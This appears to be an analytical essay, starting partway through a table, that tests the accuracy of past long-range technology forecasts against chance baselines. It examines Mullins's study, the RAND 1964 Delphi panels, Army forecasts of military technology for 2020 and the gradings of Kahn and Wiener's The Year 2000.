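| 30 years | 19 years | 32% |
| 36 years | 22.6 years | 38% |

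To get a single figure, Mullins assumed the guesser picks a horizon between 1 and 36 years at random. The average over those 36 horizons is 21 per cent.

However, every forecast in the study was for at least ten years ahead, so the average should exclude the short horizons, where guessing rarely works. Without them, the average is 25 per cent. It is also about 25 per cent if we weight the horizons roughly as they occur in the sample, where 252 of the 423 forecasts were for more than twenty years ahead.

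Forecasts became less accurate relative to chance as the horizon lengthened. The hit rate was 34 per cent for ten-year forecasts, 34 per cent for 11 to 20 years and 37 per cent for more than 20 years, and Mullins concluded that no time frame was more accurate than another. But the window for a hit widened with the horizon, so a random guess would have scored about 12, 17 and 31 per cent. The ten-year forecasts therefore did nearly three times as well as chance, while the longest did only slightly better than chance.

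In the first Tauri study, accuracy fell steeply at longer ranges, even though the window for a correct forecast widened. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gives the study's hit rates as 38 to 39 per cent for forecasts of up to ten years and 14 per cent for longer ones. If the 59-year span also suits that sample, random guesses would be right 13 per cent of the time at 11 years and more often at longer ranges. The study's long-range forecasts would then have been no better than guesses.

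### Testing the methods against chance

Mullins tested each method against the 21 per cent baseline and concluded that all seven were more accurate than an uninformed guess. The test cannot show this, because its null hypothesis was that the method's true hit rate is at least 21 per cent. A statistical test rejects its null hypothesis only if the results would be very unlikely were it true, so this test could show only that a method is worse than chance. If the test did not reject the null hypothesis, the method may be better than chance, equal to it or even somewhat worse.

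The study counts the expert panel and source analysis among the methods that beat a random guess, although both scored below the baseline. The expert panel had 10 hits in 58, or 17 per cent, and source analysis had one in eight. The study includes them because neither result was low enough to prove that the method was worse than guessing.

To show that a method beats chance, we have to start from the assumption that it does not. If a method with h hits in n forecasts is only as good as guessing, the probability of getting at least that many hits is:

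p = Σ C(n, k) × 0.21ᵏ × 0.79ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from h to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n forecasts come true. A small p means luck is a poor explanation. The table gives results for Mullins's baseline and for the 25 per cent baseline that fits the sample better.

| Method | Hits | p, if chance is 21% | p, if chance is 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 38 of 78 | Below 0.000001 | 0.000005 |
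| Computer models | 41 of 107 | 0.00003 | 0.002 |
| Qualitative trends | 15 of 36 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| Scenarios | 40 of 128 | 0.004 | 0.07 |
| Expert panel | 10 of 58 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

If a random guess is right 21 per cent of the time, every method except the expert panel does clearly better than guessing, even if we require p < 0.01 to allow for running five tests. If a random guess is right 25 per cent of the time, scenarios no longer meet even the usual threshold of 0.05, but quantitative trends and models still meet it comfortably.

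The same four-point difference in the baseline determines whether the expert panel did worse than chance or just no better. One of Mullins's appendix tables repeats the original test with nine panel hits in 61. It gives a p of 0.04, low enough to conclude that the panel did worse than guessing. The table is labelled with a baseline of 21 per cent, but its results match a baseline of 25. At 21 per cent, p would be about 0.15, too high to conclude that the panel differed from chance.

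The 2012 finding that six of eight methods beat a random guess may have the same flaw, because Mullins used tests developed for the two earlier studies.

### How far to trust the baseline

Muehlhauser doubts the baselines in both the 2013 and 2018 studies, and the way the 2018 baseline was built supports his doubts about it. Its 59-year span depends on the forecasters' own largest error, so worse forecasts make the baseline easier to beat. If Mullins had kept the supposed bazooka forecast, which had an error of 42 years, the span would have been 78 years and the baseline only 16 per cent.

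The formula also does not fit forecasts that gave a range of years. RAND's forecast of a central data store covered the 21 years from 1971 to 1991, which is 36 per cent of the span, but the formula gives 19 per cent for a forecast with the same midpoint. The published midpoints and ranges are enough to calculate a separate baseline for each forecast, which would be fairer than a single average.

It is hard to decide what a random guesser should have to guess, because the baseline assumes that every event happens within the 59 years, and 187 of the 423 events had not happened. Suppose a guesser has to give only dates for the expert panel's 58 events. Only 19 of those events happened, so with a 21 per cent chance on each, the guesser would get about four hits, compared with the panel's ten. By that standard, the panel had some skill at timing, though less than it seems, because many of its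 ranges were wide. If the chance were 36 per cent, as it was for the data store, a guesser would get about seven hits, and ten would no longer be clearly better.

This more lenient comparison doesn't penalize the panel for predicting 39 events that never happened, which is a serious failure if the client wants to know what to prepare for. But the panel's poor hit rate mostly reflects its choice of events and is weaker evidence of how well it could date them.

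### Differences between documents and subjects

Each method's forecasts come from particular documents, a problem that even a perfect chance baseline wouldn't fix. Of the 61 expert-panel forecasts, 60 come from RAND's 1964 study, and the other, a miss, comes from a US intelligence report. All the qualitative trend forecasts come from one NASA report, so comparing the two methods largely means comparing two documents.

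The quantitative forecasts come from three documents, with very different results:

| Document | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| NASA, *Outlook for Space* | 19 of 28 | 68% |
| United Nations, on urban and rural population | 17 of 40 | 43% |
| Food and Agriculture Organization, *Agriculture: Toward 2000* | 2 of 10 | 20% |

The gap between the best and worst of these is wider than the gap between quantitative trends and the expert panel. NASA's document supplies half the hits. Without it, the hit rate falls to 38 per cent, the same as for computer models. The graders also needed moderate interpretation to judge 79 per cent of the NASA forecasts, a higher share than for any other document. Their verdicts may still be right, but they are weak evidence that calculation works better than opinion.

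The United Nations document also looks less impressive when compared with random guessing, which has a 33 per cent chance of a hit for a forecast made in 1969 for the year 2000.

Forecasts in the same document are not independent trials either. They share authors, assumptions and often data, so if a team overestimates birth rates, its forecasts for dozens of cities may all fail together. Survey statisticians allow for such clustering by calculating an effective sample size:

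effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the average number of forecasts per document and r measures how alike the outcomes within a document are. An r of 0.1 seems reasonable, since the three quantitative documents differ by roughly that much. The 78 quantitative forecasts then carry as much information as about 22 independent ones, and the 128 scenario forecasts as much as about 31.

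Even with samples that small, and against a baseline of 21 per cent, quantitative trends do better than chance (p of about 0.002), and so do models (about 0.02). Scenarios (about 0.10) and qualitative trends (about 0.2) do not. These figures are rough, but they suggest there is good evidence that only two of the five methods beat a random guess.

Differences in subject also complicate the comparison. Only 18 per cent of economic forecasts were hits, against 41 per cent for population and 37 per cent for technology. Of the 91 economic forecasts, 53 per cent used scenarios, 37 per cent models and 10 per cent quantitative trends. If economic forecasts were equally hard for every method, leaving them out would raise the hit rate to about 37 per cent for scenarios, 46 per cent for models and 51 per cent for quantitative trends. The lead of quantitative trends over models would shrink from ten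 points to five.

An older collection of forecasts supports this. In 1976, George Wise sorted them into 18 areas of technology, according to *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, part of a textbook on technology forecasting. The share that came true ranged from 18 per cent for housing to 78 per cent for new materials, with a median of 45 per cent. The textbook calls this "much better than chance" but gives no baseline. Still, success rates varied about twice as much between subjects as they did between methods in the 2018 study.

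The unverified forecasts could also change the ranking, because the analysts checked a much larger share of the forecasts in some documents than in others. For example, the project's spreadsheet lists 38 usable forecasts from the agriculture report that combined several methods. The analysts verified seven, and all seven were hits, but that is too few to show that the other 31 were also right. The rest of the sample has the same problem to a lesser degree, with 43 per cent of its forecasts unverified.

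Knowing the method also did little to help predict which individual forecasts would succeed. Mullins modelled the timing errors statistically, using combinations of up to four attributes, including method, subject and horizon. No combination came close to explaining the required 80 per cent of the variation. That is a very high standard, but the plots showed no visible pattern either.

### Military forecasts for 2020

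Kott and Perconti judged long-range forecasting far more favourably. Both senior figures at the US Army Research Laboratory, they collected forecasts of military technology in 2020 that were published between 1991 and 2000. They found 81 usable statements in five sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten Army scientists graded the statements from 0 for entirely false to 1 for entirely true, each judging only those within their expertise. The average score was 0.76. Kott and Perconti again put accuracy at 76 per cent or better in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), a summary for the NATO Defense College.

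Kott and Perconti note that this is far above the 14 per cent found in the first Tauri study, but the two studies counted successes differently. The Tauri team required an event to happen near a particular date. The Army study counted a technology, however early it appeared, if a tested system, a commercial product or even an experimental deployment existed anywhere in the world by 2020. Dropping the timing requirement raises scores a great deal. In the 2018 study, 56 per cent of the events had happened at some date, but only 36 per cent on time.

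The Army study has no chance baseline, and one would be hard to construct. The predicted technologies range from a precision-guided mortar round to an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, and nobody recorded how likely each seemed in the 1990s. Forecasters who mostly named weapons already in development would score well without seeing far ahead. Kott and Perconti also turned cautious statements, such as that a technology might be available if research went well, into definite predictions. They acknowledge that they did not count technologies that nobody predicted, which can be the most damaging forecasting failures for an army.

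Comparing forecasts within the study is more informative, because the same graders applied the same rule to all of them. Forecasts about information technology (sensing, command systems, and cyber and electronic warfare) scored 0.87 on average, and forecasts about physical technology (weapons, vehicles and protection) scored 0.65. If a score of at least 0.5 counts as correct, 36 of the 38 information technology forecasts were right, compared with 30 of the 43 physical technology forecasts. That gap is unlikely to be due to luck (p = 0.004). If a score of 0.5 counts as wrong, the gap is smaller but still statistically significant (p = 0.035).

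Fye and colleagues found the same advantage for computing using different forecasts and a stricter rule. Because the two studies agree, the effect of subject is more credible than the ranking of methods, which rests on a handful of documents. Forecasters may have done better on computing because it was easier to predict, not because they understood it better than other fields.

### What a naive baseline would add

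A chance baseline assumes a guesser who knows nothing, but in 1970 anyone who read a newspaper knew that the world's population was growing and that computers were improving. Beating a random date therefore shows only that a forecaster knew something. Comparing the forecast with a naive baseline, such as a straight continuation of the past trend, would show whether the forecaster's work added anything to what was already obvious.

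Muehlhauser quotes a forecast from 1980 that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The population was about 6.1 billion in 2000 and passed 6.35 billion in about 2003. The forecast looked 20 years ahead, so its tolerance window runs from 1994 to 2006 and it counts as a hit. A random guess would have had a 22 per cent chance of being a hit.

A straight-line extrapolation would also have scored a hit. The population was about 2.5 billion in 1950 and grew by 1.6 billion over the next 25 years. Extending that line gives 5.7 billion for 2000, a figure the population passed in about 1995. The published forecast was more accurate, with an error of about 0.25 billion against 0.4 billion, but both count as hits, so they look equally impressive when compared with chance.

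Comparing forecasts with naive baselines would also show how impressive the good results for quantitative trends are, since extrapolating a trend is often little more than extending a line through past data. It would show whether scenario writers, modellers and panels could have done better on their own questions by extending a line too. Some earlier research suggests that added judgement can do harm. Mullins cites a 1983 study by Carbone and colleagues in which quantitative forecasts became less accurate after experts reviewed and modified them.

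Inventions rarely have a data series to extend, but a forecaster can predict "no change" instead. Someone in 1964 who predicted that none of the expert panel's 58 events would happen would have been right about at least 39 of them. The panel had given dates by which it thought each event had an even chance of happening, so it expected about half to have happened by those dates. Decades later only a third had, so the panel was too optimistic about whether the events would happen at all.

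## Expert panels: the RAND study of 1964 and its successors

Gordon and Helmer published the RAND study's questionnaires along with its results, so a reader can follow a forecast from the first question to the final date and compare it with what happened. We cannot tell from the study's poor hit rate which predictions failed, or whether the Delphi procedure was to blame.

### Four rounds of questionnaires

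The study had six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. The 82 people who took part included 20 engineers, 17 physical scientists, 14 mathematicians and logicians, 12 economists and 5 writers. Among them were the science-fiction authors Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, the physicist Dennis Gabor and the mathematician Richard Hamming. The panels did not meet. Each answered four questionnaires, about two months apart. The science panel's rounds went as follows:

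1. Members listed inventions and discoveries that they thought were urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. The organisers merged the answers into 49 items.
2. For each item, members divided 100 percentage points among a series of periods, according to when they thought it would happen. The organisers used this to work out the year by which each member gave the item an even chance. They then found the median of those years and the quartiles, which mark off the earliest and latest quarter of the answers.
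3. The organisers announced a consensus on 10 items and invited objections. They picked 17 of the other 39 for more questions, reworded some of them, and asked members with unusually early or late dates to explain why.
4. Members saw the majority's view beside the minority's reasons, and gave their final dates.

Forecast dates could change a lot during this process. The median for widespread use of drugs that change personality went from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983, and the middle half of the answers narrowed from 1984–2050 to 1980–2000. But the organisers had also changed the question from "popular use" of such drugs to socially accepted use of non-narcotic ones, so we can't tell how much of the shift came from hearing other people's views.

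On the repeated questions, the range covering the middle half of the answers typically narrowed to five-eighths of its original width. The automation panel converged least, with its range narrowing to 73 per cent of the original. Ten people answered that panel's first questionnaire and nineteen answered its last. The published participation figures imply that 26 people took part in total and that only four answered all four rounds. The panel's final dates therefore reflect changes in membership as well as changes of opinion.

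The answers remained far apart even after four rounds. Gordon and Helmer found that if the median date for an event was *x* years away, the middle half of the answers typically ran from two-thirds of *x* to five-thirds of *x*. For a median date of 2000, that range is 1988 to 2024.

### The automation panel's 25 items

Gordon and Helmer charted the automation items in order of their median dates and stated five of the medians in the text. Those five put limits on the others. For example, items listed between aircraft tracking (1974) and automatic management decisions (1979) must have medians between those years. In the table, "on time" means within the 30 per cent margin that Mullins used.

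| Item | Panel's median date | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold rise in investment in computers for process control | 1974 or earlier | Industrial plants adopted them widely by the early 1970s | Probably on time |
| Predictive tracking of all aircraft | 1974 | US control centres automated radar tracking in the 1970s, but many small aircraft fly outside the system | Cannot be scored |
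| Link from shops to banks to check credit and record sales | 1974–79 | Electronic card checks began in 1973 and spread during the decade | On time |
| Simple teaching machines in wide use | 1974–79 | Depends on what counts as "simple" | Cannot be scored |
| Office automation that displaces 25% of the workforce | 1974–79 | US clerical employment grew during the 1970s | Late, if at all |
| Education as a respectable leisure pastime | 1974–79 | No clear test | Cannot be scored |
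| Sophisticated teaching machines in wide use | 1974–79 | Spread with cheap personal computers in the 1980s and 1990s | Late |
| Automatic libraries that find and copy texts | 1974–79 | Large digital libraries opened in the 1990s | Late |
| Automated search for legal information | 1974–79 | The Lexis service opened in 1973 | On time |
| Automatic translator with correct grammar | 1974–79 | Late 2010s | Late |
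| Automated rapid transit | 1974–79 | A driverless system opened in Morgantown, West Virginia, in 1975 | On time |
| Automatic decisions in management and national planning | 1979 | No clear test | Cannot be scored |
| Electronic artificial limbs, radar for the blind | 1979–90 | Electrically powered hands were in use in the 1960s | Early |
| Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | 1979–90 | Doctors in Leeds tested a program on patients in 1971 | Early |
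| Mass-produced computers with "motivation by education" | 1979–90 | Meaning unclear | Cannot be scored |
| Robots for refuse collection, housework and sewer inspection | 1979–90 | Robot vacuum cleaners sold widely from 2002 | Late |
| Tax collection by computers with access to all business records | 1979–90 | Tax offices have the computers but seldom such full access | Late, if at all |
| Machine that scores above 150 on an IQ test | 1990 | 2020s | Late |
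| Universal language that grows out of automated communication | 1990–2010 | None | Has not happened |
| Legislation by automated plebiscite | 1990–2010 | Some Swiss voters have cast referendum votes online since 2003 | Cannot be scored |
| Automated highways and car autopilots | 1990–2010 | Driverless taxis arrived in 2020, but automated highways did not | Cannot be scored |
| Newspapers transmitted to the home and printed there | 1990–2010 | Newspapers went online in the mid-1990s, but few readers print them | On time, on a loose reading |
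| Direct link between brain and computer that extends intelligence | 2010 | Implants let paralysed people move a cursor from 2004 | Has not happened |
| International agreements that guarantee everyone an economic minimum | 2024 | None, but the margin runs to 2042 | Still open |
| Centralised wiretapping | 2024 or later | The US government collected telephone records in bulk from 2001 | Early |

Of the automation panel's 25 items, seven cannot be scored and one is still open. Of the other 17, five happened on time, three were early, seven were late or may never happen, and two have not happened. The five on-time items give a hit rate of 29 per cent, or 18 per cent if the two doubtful hits are counted as misses. A random guess would score 22 per cent at a horizon of 20 years, so the panel was not clearly better than chance at dating events. If the three early items also count as hits, because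 the panel did foresee them, the rate rises to 47 per cent.

Most of the panel's correct predictions involved computers that recorded, searched or transmitted information, or ran vehicles on fixed tracks. Machines that had to understand language or find their way around a home arrived later than the panel predicted. The panel was also too optimistic about changes that depended on institutions, such as giving tax offices access to every firm's books.

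Several items failed because nobody had defined them. One respondent complained that two people could agree completely about technology and politics and still give very different answers because they understood the questions differently.

### Why Mullins found only 11 hits

Mullins checked 61 forecasts from the whole RAND study and counted 11 hits. The published hit rate of 16.4 per cent is wrong, since 11 out of 61 is 18 per cent. The expert-panel category has only ten hits because Mullins classed one of the 61 forecasts as a scenario, and it was apparently the eleventh hit.

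Most of the predicted events had not happened at all, but the dates Mullins graded may have made the panels' timing look worse than it was. Some of the forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer's chapters describing the world in 1984 and in 2000. These chapters include everything the panels expected by each of those years, so an event with a median date of 1968 appears under 1984.

The grade for the world satellite communication system depends on which part of the report the grader uses. The space panel's median was 1968, and its middle half ran from 1967 to 1970. The Intelsat network achieved global coverage in 1969, so the panel was off by one year. A grader who takes the forecast from the chapter on 1984 would record that the system arrived 15 years early, which is a miss under the 30 per cent rule.

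This may help explain why the 19 events in Mullins's calculation came, on average, 6.3 years earlier than predicted. Mullins left out three outliers, two that came 42 and 29 years early and one that came 25 years late. Including them would make the average 7.5 years early.

Some developments seem to have arrived earlier than forecast because they already existed in 1964. Besides the supposed bazooka, Mullins mentions a forecast that "general immunizations" against viral and bacterial diseases would be available in 2000, and points out that vaccines against particular diseases had existed since the early twentieth century. But the panel must have known about those vaccines, and the wording of its item, "biochemical general immunization", with a median date of 1994, suggests a broad protection against such diseases that still doesn't exist. On that reading, the forecast was too optimistic.

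A few such misreadings can greatly change the average. If three of the 19 events had errors of −20 years for this reason, the average for the other 16 would be 3.7 years early. The automation items show no sign of excessive caution, since more than twice as many were late as early.

Bauman counts automatic translation among the successes because machine translators now exist. The automation panel expected one with correct grammar in the 1970s, about 40 years too early. One could reasonably call the forecast a success or, because of the date, a failure, but Bauman's verdict would have been of little use to a planner who had prepared for automatic translation in the 1970s.

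### The automatic factory

Later panels made similar forecasts about manufacturing. *A 1975 Technology Forecast* (Baudin, 2020) quotes a conference paper on a Delphi survey by the International Institution for Production Engineering Research. The panel reached good consensus on 94 events, 24 of which pointed to automatic factories, run throughout by computers, becoming "a full-blown reality" long before 2000.

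Two of the paper's central events can be checked. The median answers were that by 1980 manufacturers would widely use software that fully automated and optimised every step in making a part, and that by 1985 complete plants would be automated and optimised in the same way. But manufacturers spent much of the 1980s trying to connect separate programs for design, planning and machining. The Japanese robot maker Fanuc has run production unattended for weeks at a time since about 2001, but such factories are still rare.

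Both forecasts were therefore too early. Two events out of 94 are too few to calculate a hit rate, especially since the paper's author chose them to illustrate the boldest part of the forecast. But they show that a panel of specialists could agree closely about their own industry and be wrong by decades.

### What averaging can remove

The argument for Delphi is partly statistical. If one member's guess is too early and another's is too late, their errors tend to cancel out when we combine them. But an error that everyone shares does not cancel. For a simple average of independent answers:

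expected squared error of the panel = b² + s² ÷ n

The average of a panel's forecasts is typically off by √(b² + s²/n), where b is the error that all members share, s is the typical size of their individual errors and n is the number of members. Suppose the shared error is 10 years and the individual errors are typically 20 years. One member would be off by about 22 years, a panel of 19 (the size of the automation panel in its last round) by about 11, and a panel of a thousand still by about 10. Delphi uses the median instead of the average, which protects against a few extreme answers but not against a shared error.

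Anonymity is meant to keep panel members' errors independent, because members can't defer to a famous colleague or a persuasive speaker. Some evidence suggests that this helps. Mullins cites research by the forecasting specialist J. Scott Armstrong, who found that averaging experts' separate forecasts gave markedly better results than having them produce one together.

There is also evidence that feedback improves answers. Dalkey reports in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that answers usually converge most between the first and second rounds and, where accuracy can be checked, become more accurate over successive rounds. RAND's experiments used questions whose answers the researchers could readily verify. On such questions, some panel members may already know roughly the right answer, and feedback can spread their knowledge to the others. The improvement may not carry over to long-range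 forecasts, since nobody in 1964 knew when a machine would pass an IQ test.

The RAND panels were not fully independent either. About half of the respondents worked for RAND or advised it, and the organisers sent every respondent the questionnaires for all six panels. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that anonymous feedback still exerts mild social pressure, and listed the relative effects of pressure and persuasion as a subject for further research.

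### Errors that the whole panel shared

The space panel's members agreed closely about the next 15 years, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the firm timetable of the space programme. They all assumed the programme would keep to this timetable, and for the first few years it did. The panel's median forecast for a crewed Moon landing fell between 1968 and 1970, and Apollo 11 landed in 1969. But the panel also forecast a permanent lunar base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984, and a crewed landing on Mars by 2000. None of this happened, because the US government cut spending on space once the race to the Moon was nearly won, a political decision that the members' knowledge of engineering did not help them foresee.

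The population panel made a similar mistake about birth rates. It expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, but there were about 6.1 billion. Extending the growth rate of the early 1960s, about 2 per cent a year, from the panel's starting figure of 3.1 billion would have given roughly 6.5 billion, an error of 0.4 billion compared with the panel's 1 billion. The panel also expected only about 8 billion people in 2100, a figure the world passed in 2022. Gordon and Helmer wondered whether the forecast would have stayed so optimistic if members had examined one another's reasons for another round or two.

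Agreement between panels did not guarantee accuracy. The science panel's median forecast for automatic translators fell between 1971 and 1975, and the automation panel's median forecast for a grammatical one fell between 1974 and 1979. In 1966, a committee advising the US government reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. Both panels had apparently assumed that the rapid progress of the 1950s would continue.

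A Delphi panel can correct shared errors, since a member who disagrees can give reasons and perhaps persuade the others. But this works only if somebody on the panel doubts the common assumption and the organisers pursue the objection. Gordon and Helmer conceded that they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority opinions and had dropped some items too early.

Minority opinions were sometimes wrong. The science panel expected that by 2000 doctors would be able to correct some hereditary defects by modifying genes. A minority thought it would take longer or never happen, because doctors would have to intervene in the embryo. The majority's date was almost exactly right, since in 2000 a team in Paris reported that gene therapy had restored the immune systems of infants with an inherited disease.

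### Whether the later rounds helped

These results support using a panel to find out what specialists expect, and perhaps to estimate when projects already under way will finish, but not to date events decades ahead, however closely its members agree. It is harder to say whether Delphi did better or worse than other ways of consulting the same experts, because Gordon and Helmer didn't also ask them to forecast in a meeting. They admitted they could not say which method would have produced the better consensus.

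A more limited test compares a panel's earlier and later answers to the same question. For gene modification, the median moved from 1993 to 2000, closer to the actual date. For the IQ test, it moved from 1995 to 1990, further from the 2020s, though the organisers had also clarified the question. Two questions are too few to show whether feedback helped, but the study's appendix charts the successive medians for the repeated questions, so a grader could check whether the final answers were generally more accurate than the first.

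## Lists and scenarios: The Year 2000 and its graders

RAND's panels gave a separate date for each event. In *The Year 2000*, Kahn and Wiener relied on their own judgement instead of a panel's and set the end of the century as the deadline for all the innovations they predicted. Four graders have since scored the book or its lists and found hit rates from about 20 to 49 per cent.

### How the lists came about

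Muehlhauser describes *The Year 2000* as a compilation of five years of work at the Hudson Institute, which soon employed at least 80 people. Kahn and Wiener started from a "multifold trend", a set of thirteen long-term tendencies that included urbanisation, the spread of literacy and a growing capability for mass destruction. They extended these tendencies into a standard picture of the future, then described variations on it. Most of the book's scenarios are impossible to score because the variations contradict one another and Kahn and Wiener did not commit themselves to any of them.

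Kahn and Wiener committed themselves much more in the lists. An innovation qualified for the list of 100 if "a responsible opinion can be found to argue a great likelihood" that it would arrive before 2000, usually long before. This was a low bar, because one respectable advocate was enough. For example, the list included nuclear explosives for excavation and mining, which the US Atomic Energy Commission then had a programme to develop. But Kahn and Wiener also said they agreed with nearly all of the estimates, so the list reflected their own views too.

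The second list has 25 "less likely but important" possibilities, among them "true" artificial intelligence, fusion power, room-temperature superconductors and automated highways.

Many items combine several predictions. The first on the main list covers lasers and masers (which amplify microwaves as lasers amplify light) for measuring, communication, cutting, welding, power transmission, illumination and destruction. By 2000 lasers were cutting steel and carrying telephone calls, but nobody was using them to transmit power on any significant scale. A grader has to decide how much of such an item must come true for it to count as correct.

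### Eight judges

The best-known grading is by Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* Eight experts from industry and universities independently rated each of the 100 innovations on the five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?". About 45 passed, with an average rating of 2 ("Okay") or better.

Three of the four best-rated items concern computing and communication: cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers, and direct broadcasts from satellites to homes. The fourth concerns lasers. The four worst-rated are human hibernation for months or years, nuclear explosives for excavation, cheap ground-based missile defence, and human hibernation for hours or days.

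*What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), an abstract on the Bell Labs website, lists the nine fields into which Albright sorted the items. About 80 per cent of the items in computers and communication passed, compared with 50 per cent or fewer in each of the other eight fields, which include health, materials, defence, aerospace and the environment. If computers and communication supplied between 15 and 20 of the 100 items, 36 to 39 per cent of the rest passed.

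Luck probably doesn't explain that gap. Suppose the field had 15 items, of which 12 passed. If 45 passes were scattered at random over the 100 items, the probability that a given group of 15 would get 12 or more is about 0.003. Albright noticed the best of nine fields after seeing the results, so a fair test requires multiplying that probability by nine, which gives about 0.03.

### The computing and automation items

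The table covers the items on the main list that deal with computers, automation and electronic media. An item counts as a hit if most of what it describes was in ordinary use by 2000, however early it arrived.

| No. | Innovation | Situation by 2000 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Cheap one-off goods through computer analysis and automated production | Engineers ordered prototypes this way, but seldom cheaply | Partly |
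| 24 | Three-dimensional pictures, films and television | 3-D films existed before 1967, and 3-D television had not caught on | Cannot be scored |
| 25 | Automated or more mechanised housekeeping | More appliances, but no robots in ordinary use | Partly |
| 28 | General use of automation in management and production | Routine in large firms | Hit |
| 29 | Personal and business records centralised or linked by computer | Banks, credit agencies and governments all did this | Hit |
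| 54 | Automated grocery and department stores | Scanners sped up the checkout, but people still staffed the shops | Miss |
| 55 | Extensive use of robots | Hundreds of thousands in factories, few elsewhere | Partly |
| 57 | Universal real-time credit, audit and banking | Card checks took seconds, but settlement and audits took longer | Partly |
| 70 | Cheap home video recording | In most American homes by about 1990 | Hit |
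| 71 | Cheap, high-capacity worldwide communication | Fibre-optic cables, satellites and the internet | Hit |
| 72 | Video telephones, and rapid transmission of documents | Fax and email were common, video telephones were not | Partly |
| 74 | Pervasive business use of computers | Almost universal in rich countries | Hit |
| 75 | Shared computers, available to homes and firms on a meter | Common in the 1970s, then displaced by personal computers | Partly |
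| 76 | Computers as professional assistants | Common for design, calculation and literature search, weak at translation and diagnosis | Hit |
| 81 | Pagers, perhaps even pocket telephones | Hundreds of millions of mobile phones | Hit |
| 82 | Direct satellite broadcasts to homes | Common in North America, Europe and Japan | Hit |
| 83 | Very small battery televisions for under 20 dollars | About 100 dollars, or roughly 20 dollars in 1967 money | Partly |
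| 84 | Home computers to run the household and communicate | In about half of American homes, but not running them | Partly |
| 85 | Maintenance-free, long-life electronic equipment | No clear test | Cannot be scored |
| 86 | Home education by video and computer | Available, but a supplement to ordinary schooling | Partly |
| 88 | Cheap, rapid copying | Routine in offices | Hit |
| 90 | Television conferences | Many large firms used them | Hit |

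Ten of the 20 scorable items are hits, nine are partly right and one is a miss. The hit rate is 50 per cent if partial successes count as misses and 95 per cent if they count as hits. Only one of the five automation items (20, 25, 28, 54 and 55) is a clear hit. Of the other 15, nine are hits and six are partial successes, so counting each partial success as half a hit gives 80 per cent. That matches the judges' figure for computers and communication, which suggests that the judges were fairly generous to items that came only partly true.

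Even the best-rated predictions are somewhat debatable. Item 71 correctly predicted cheap worldwide communication. A three-minute call from New York to London cost about 12 dollars in the mid-1960s and well under one dollar by 2000. But the item also included high capacity for homes, and in 2000 fewer than one American household in ten had a broadband connection. Most people who went online at home used an ordinary telephone line.

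The prediction that businesses would make pervasive use of computers is hard to grade because of when it came true. Large firms depended on computers by the 1970s, and small ones bought them in the 1980s. This counts in Kahn and Wiener's favour, because they expected most innovations well before 2000. Under the 30 per cent rule that Mullins used, however, a forecast made in 1967 for 2000 is right only if the event falls between about 1990 and 2010. A grader who dated pervasive business use to the mid-1980s would have to mark one of the book's most successful predictions as wrong.

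### Four graders, four hit rates

Rantanen (2007), a Finnish engineer and science journalist, was much stricter than Albright's judges and accepted only about 20 of the 100 items. Rantanen rejected the laser item because people use lasers less than Kahn and Wiener predicted, and complained that the list missed personal computers. Item 84 makes that complaint only partly fair, though Kahn and Wiener did expect many users to share distant machines.

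The futurist Andy Hines graded the 100 items after being surprised by how low Albright's figure was. Hines found that 49 had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25 were close.

| Grader | What was graded | Clear hits | With partial or near hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rantanen | The 100 innovations | About 20% | Not given |
| Mullins | 32 forecasts from the book | 12 (37.5%) | Not counted |
| Albright | The 100 innovations | About 45% | Not counted |
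| Hines | The 100 innovations | 49% | 74% |

Albright's judges and Hines graded the same 100 items, and their scores were within about four percentage points of each other. But Hines would have reported 74 per cent if he had counted the near misses as correct, so the result depends heavily on how a grader treats partial success.

Rantanen's figure of 20 per cent is low partly because Rantanen groups items whose outcome "remains unclear" with those that did not happen. This grouping can only lower the figure, so 20 per cent is a minimum.

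Mullins graded a different set of predictions from *The Year 2000*, including forecasts of population, the labour force and national income, so the result of 12 hits in 32 is weak evidence about the list of innovations. Three of the 20 misses were so far off that Mullins excluded them from the statistical tests. One was a population forecast for 2000 that, according to the graders, had come true in 1965, two years before the book appeared. The other two were labour-force forecasts that they dated to 1968 and 1969. Experienced forecasters were unlikely to predict for 2000 a figure that the world had already passed, so the graders may have misread what these numbers referred to. Without these three misses, the hit rate is 12 in 29, or 41 per cent.

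Neither figure is impressive compared with Mullins's chance baseline. For a forecast made 33 years ahead, the tolerance window covers 20.8 years, and a random guess has a 35 per cent chance of landing in it. The 100 innovations have no similar baseline, because nobody can say how many plausible inventions a guesser could have chosen from.

### Whether Kahn and Wiener were overconfident

Only 45 per cent of the innovations passed, although the authors agreed with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. Muehlhauser considers the possibility that they meant only that 90 to 95 per cent of the items had "a great likelihood" of coming true, which could mean a probability of anything from 65 to 90 per cent. He still concludes that they were hugely overconfident.

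Muehlhauser rejects this reading because of the second list. Kahn and Wiener called its 25 items even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Even money means odds of 1 to 1, so a factor of five either way gives odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1:

lowest probability = 1 ÷ (1 + 5) = 16.7%

highest probability = 5 ÷ (5 + 1) = 83.3%

Kahn and Wiener also described the second list as "substantially less likely" than the first. If every item on the first list was more likely than every item on the second, each of the first list's 100 items must have had a probability above 83.3 per cent. People who are that sure should be wrong about fewer than 17 items in 100, but Kahn and Wiener were wrong about 55. Muehlhauser considers this worse than how untrained people usually do on general-knowledge questions, where they tend to be right 70 to 80 per cent of the time when they claim 90 per cent confidence.

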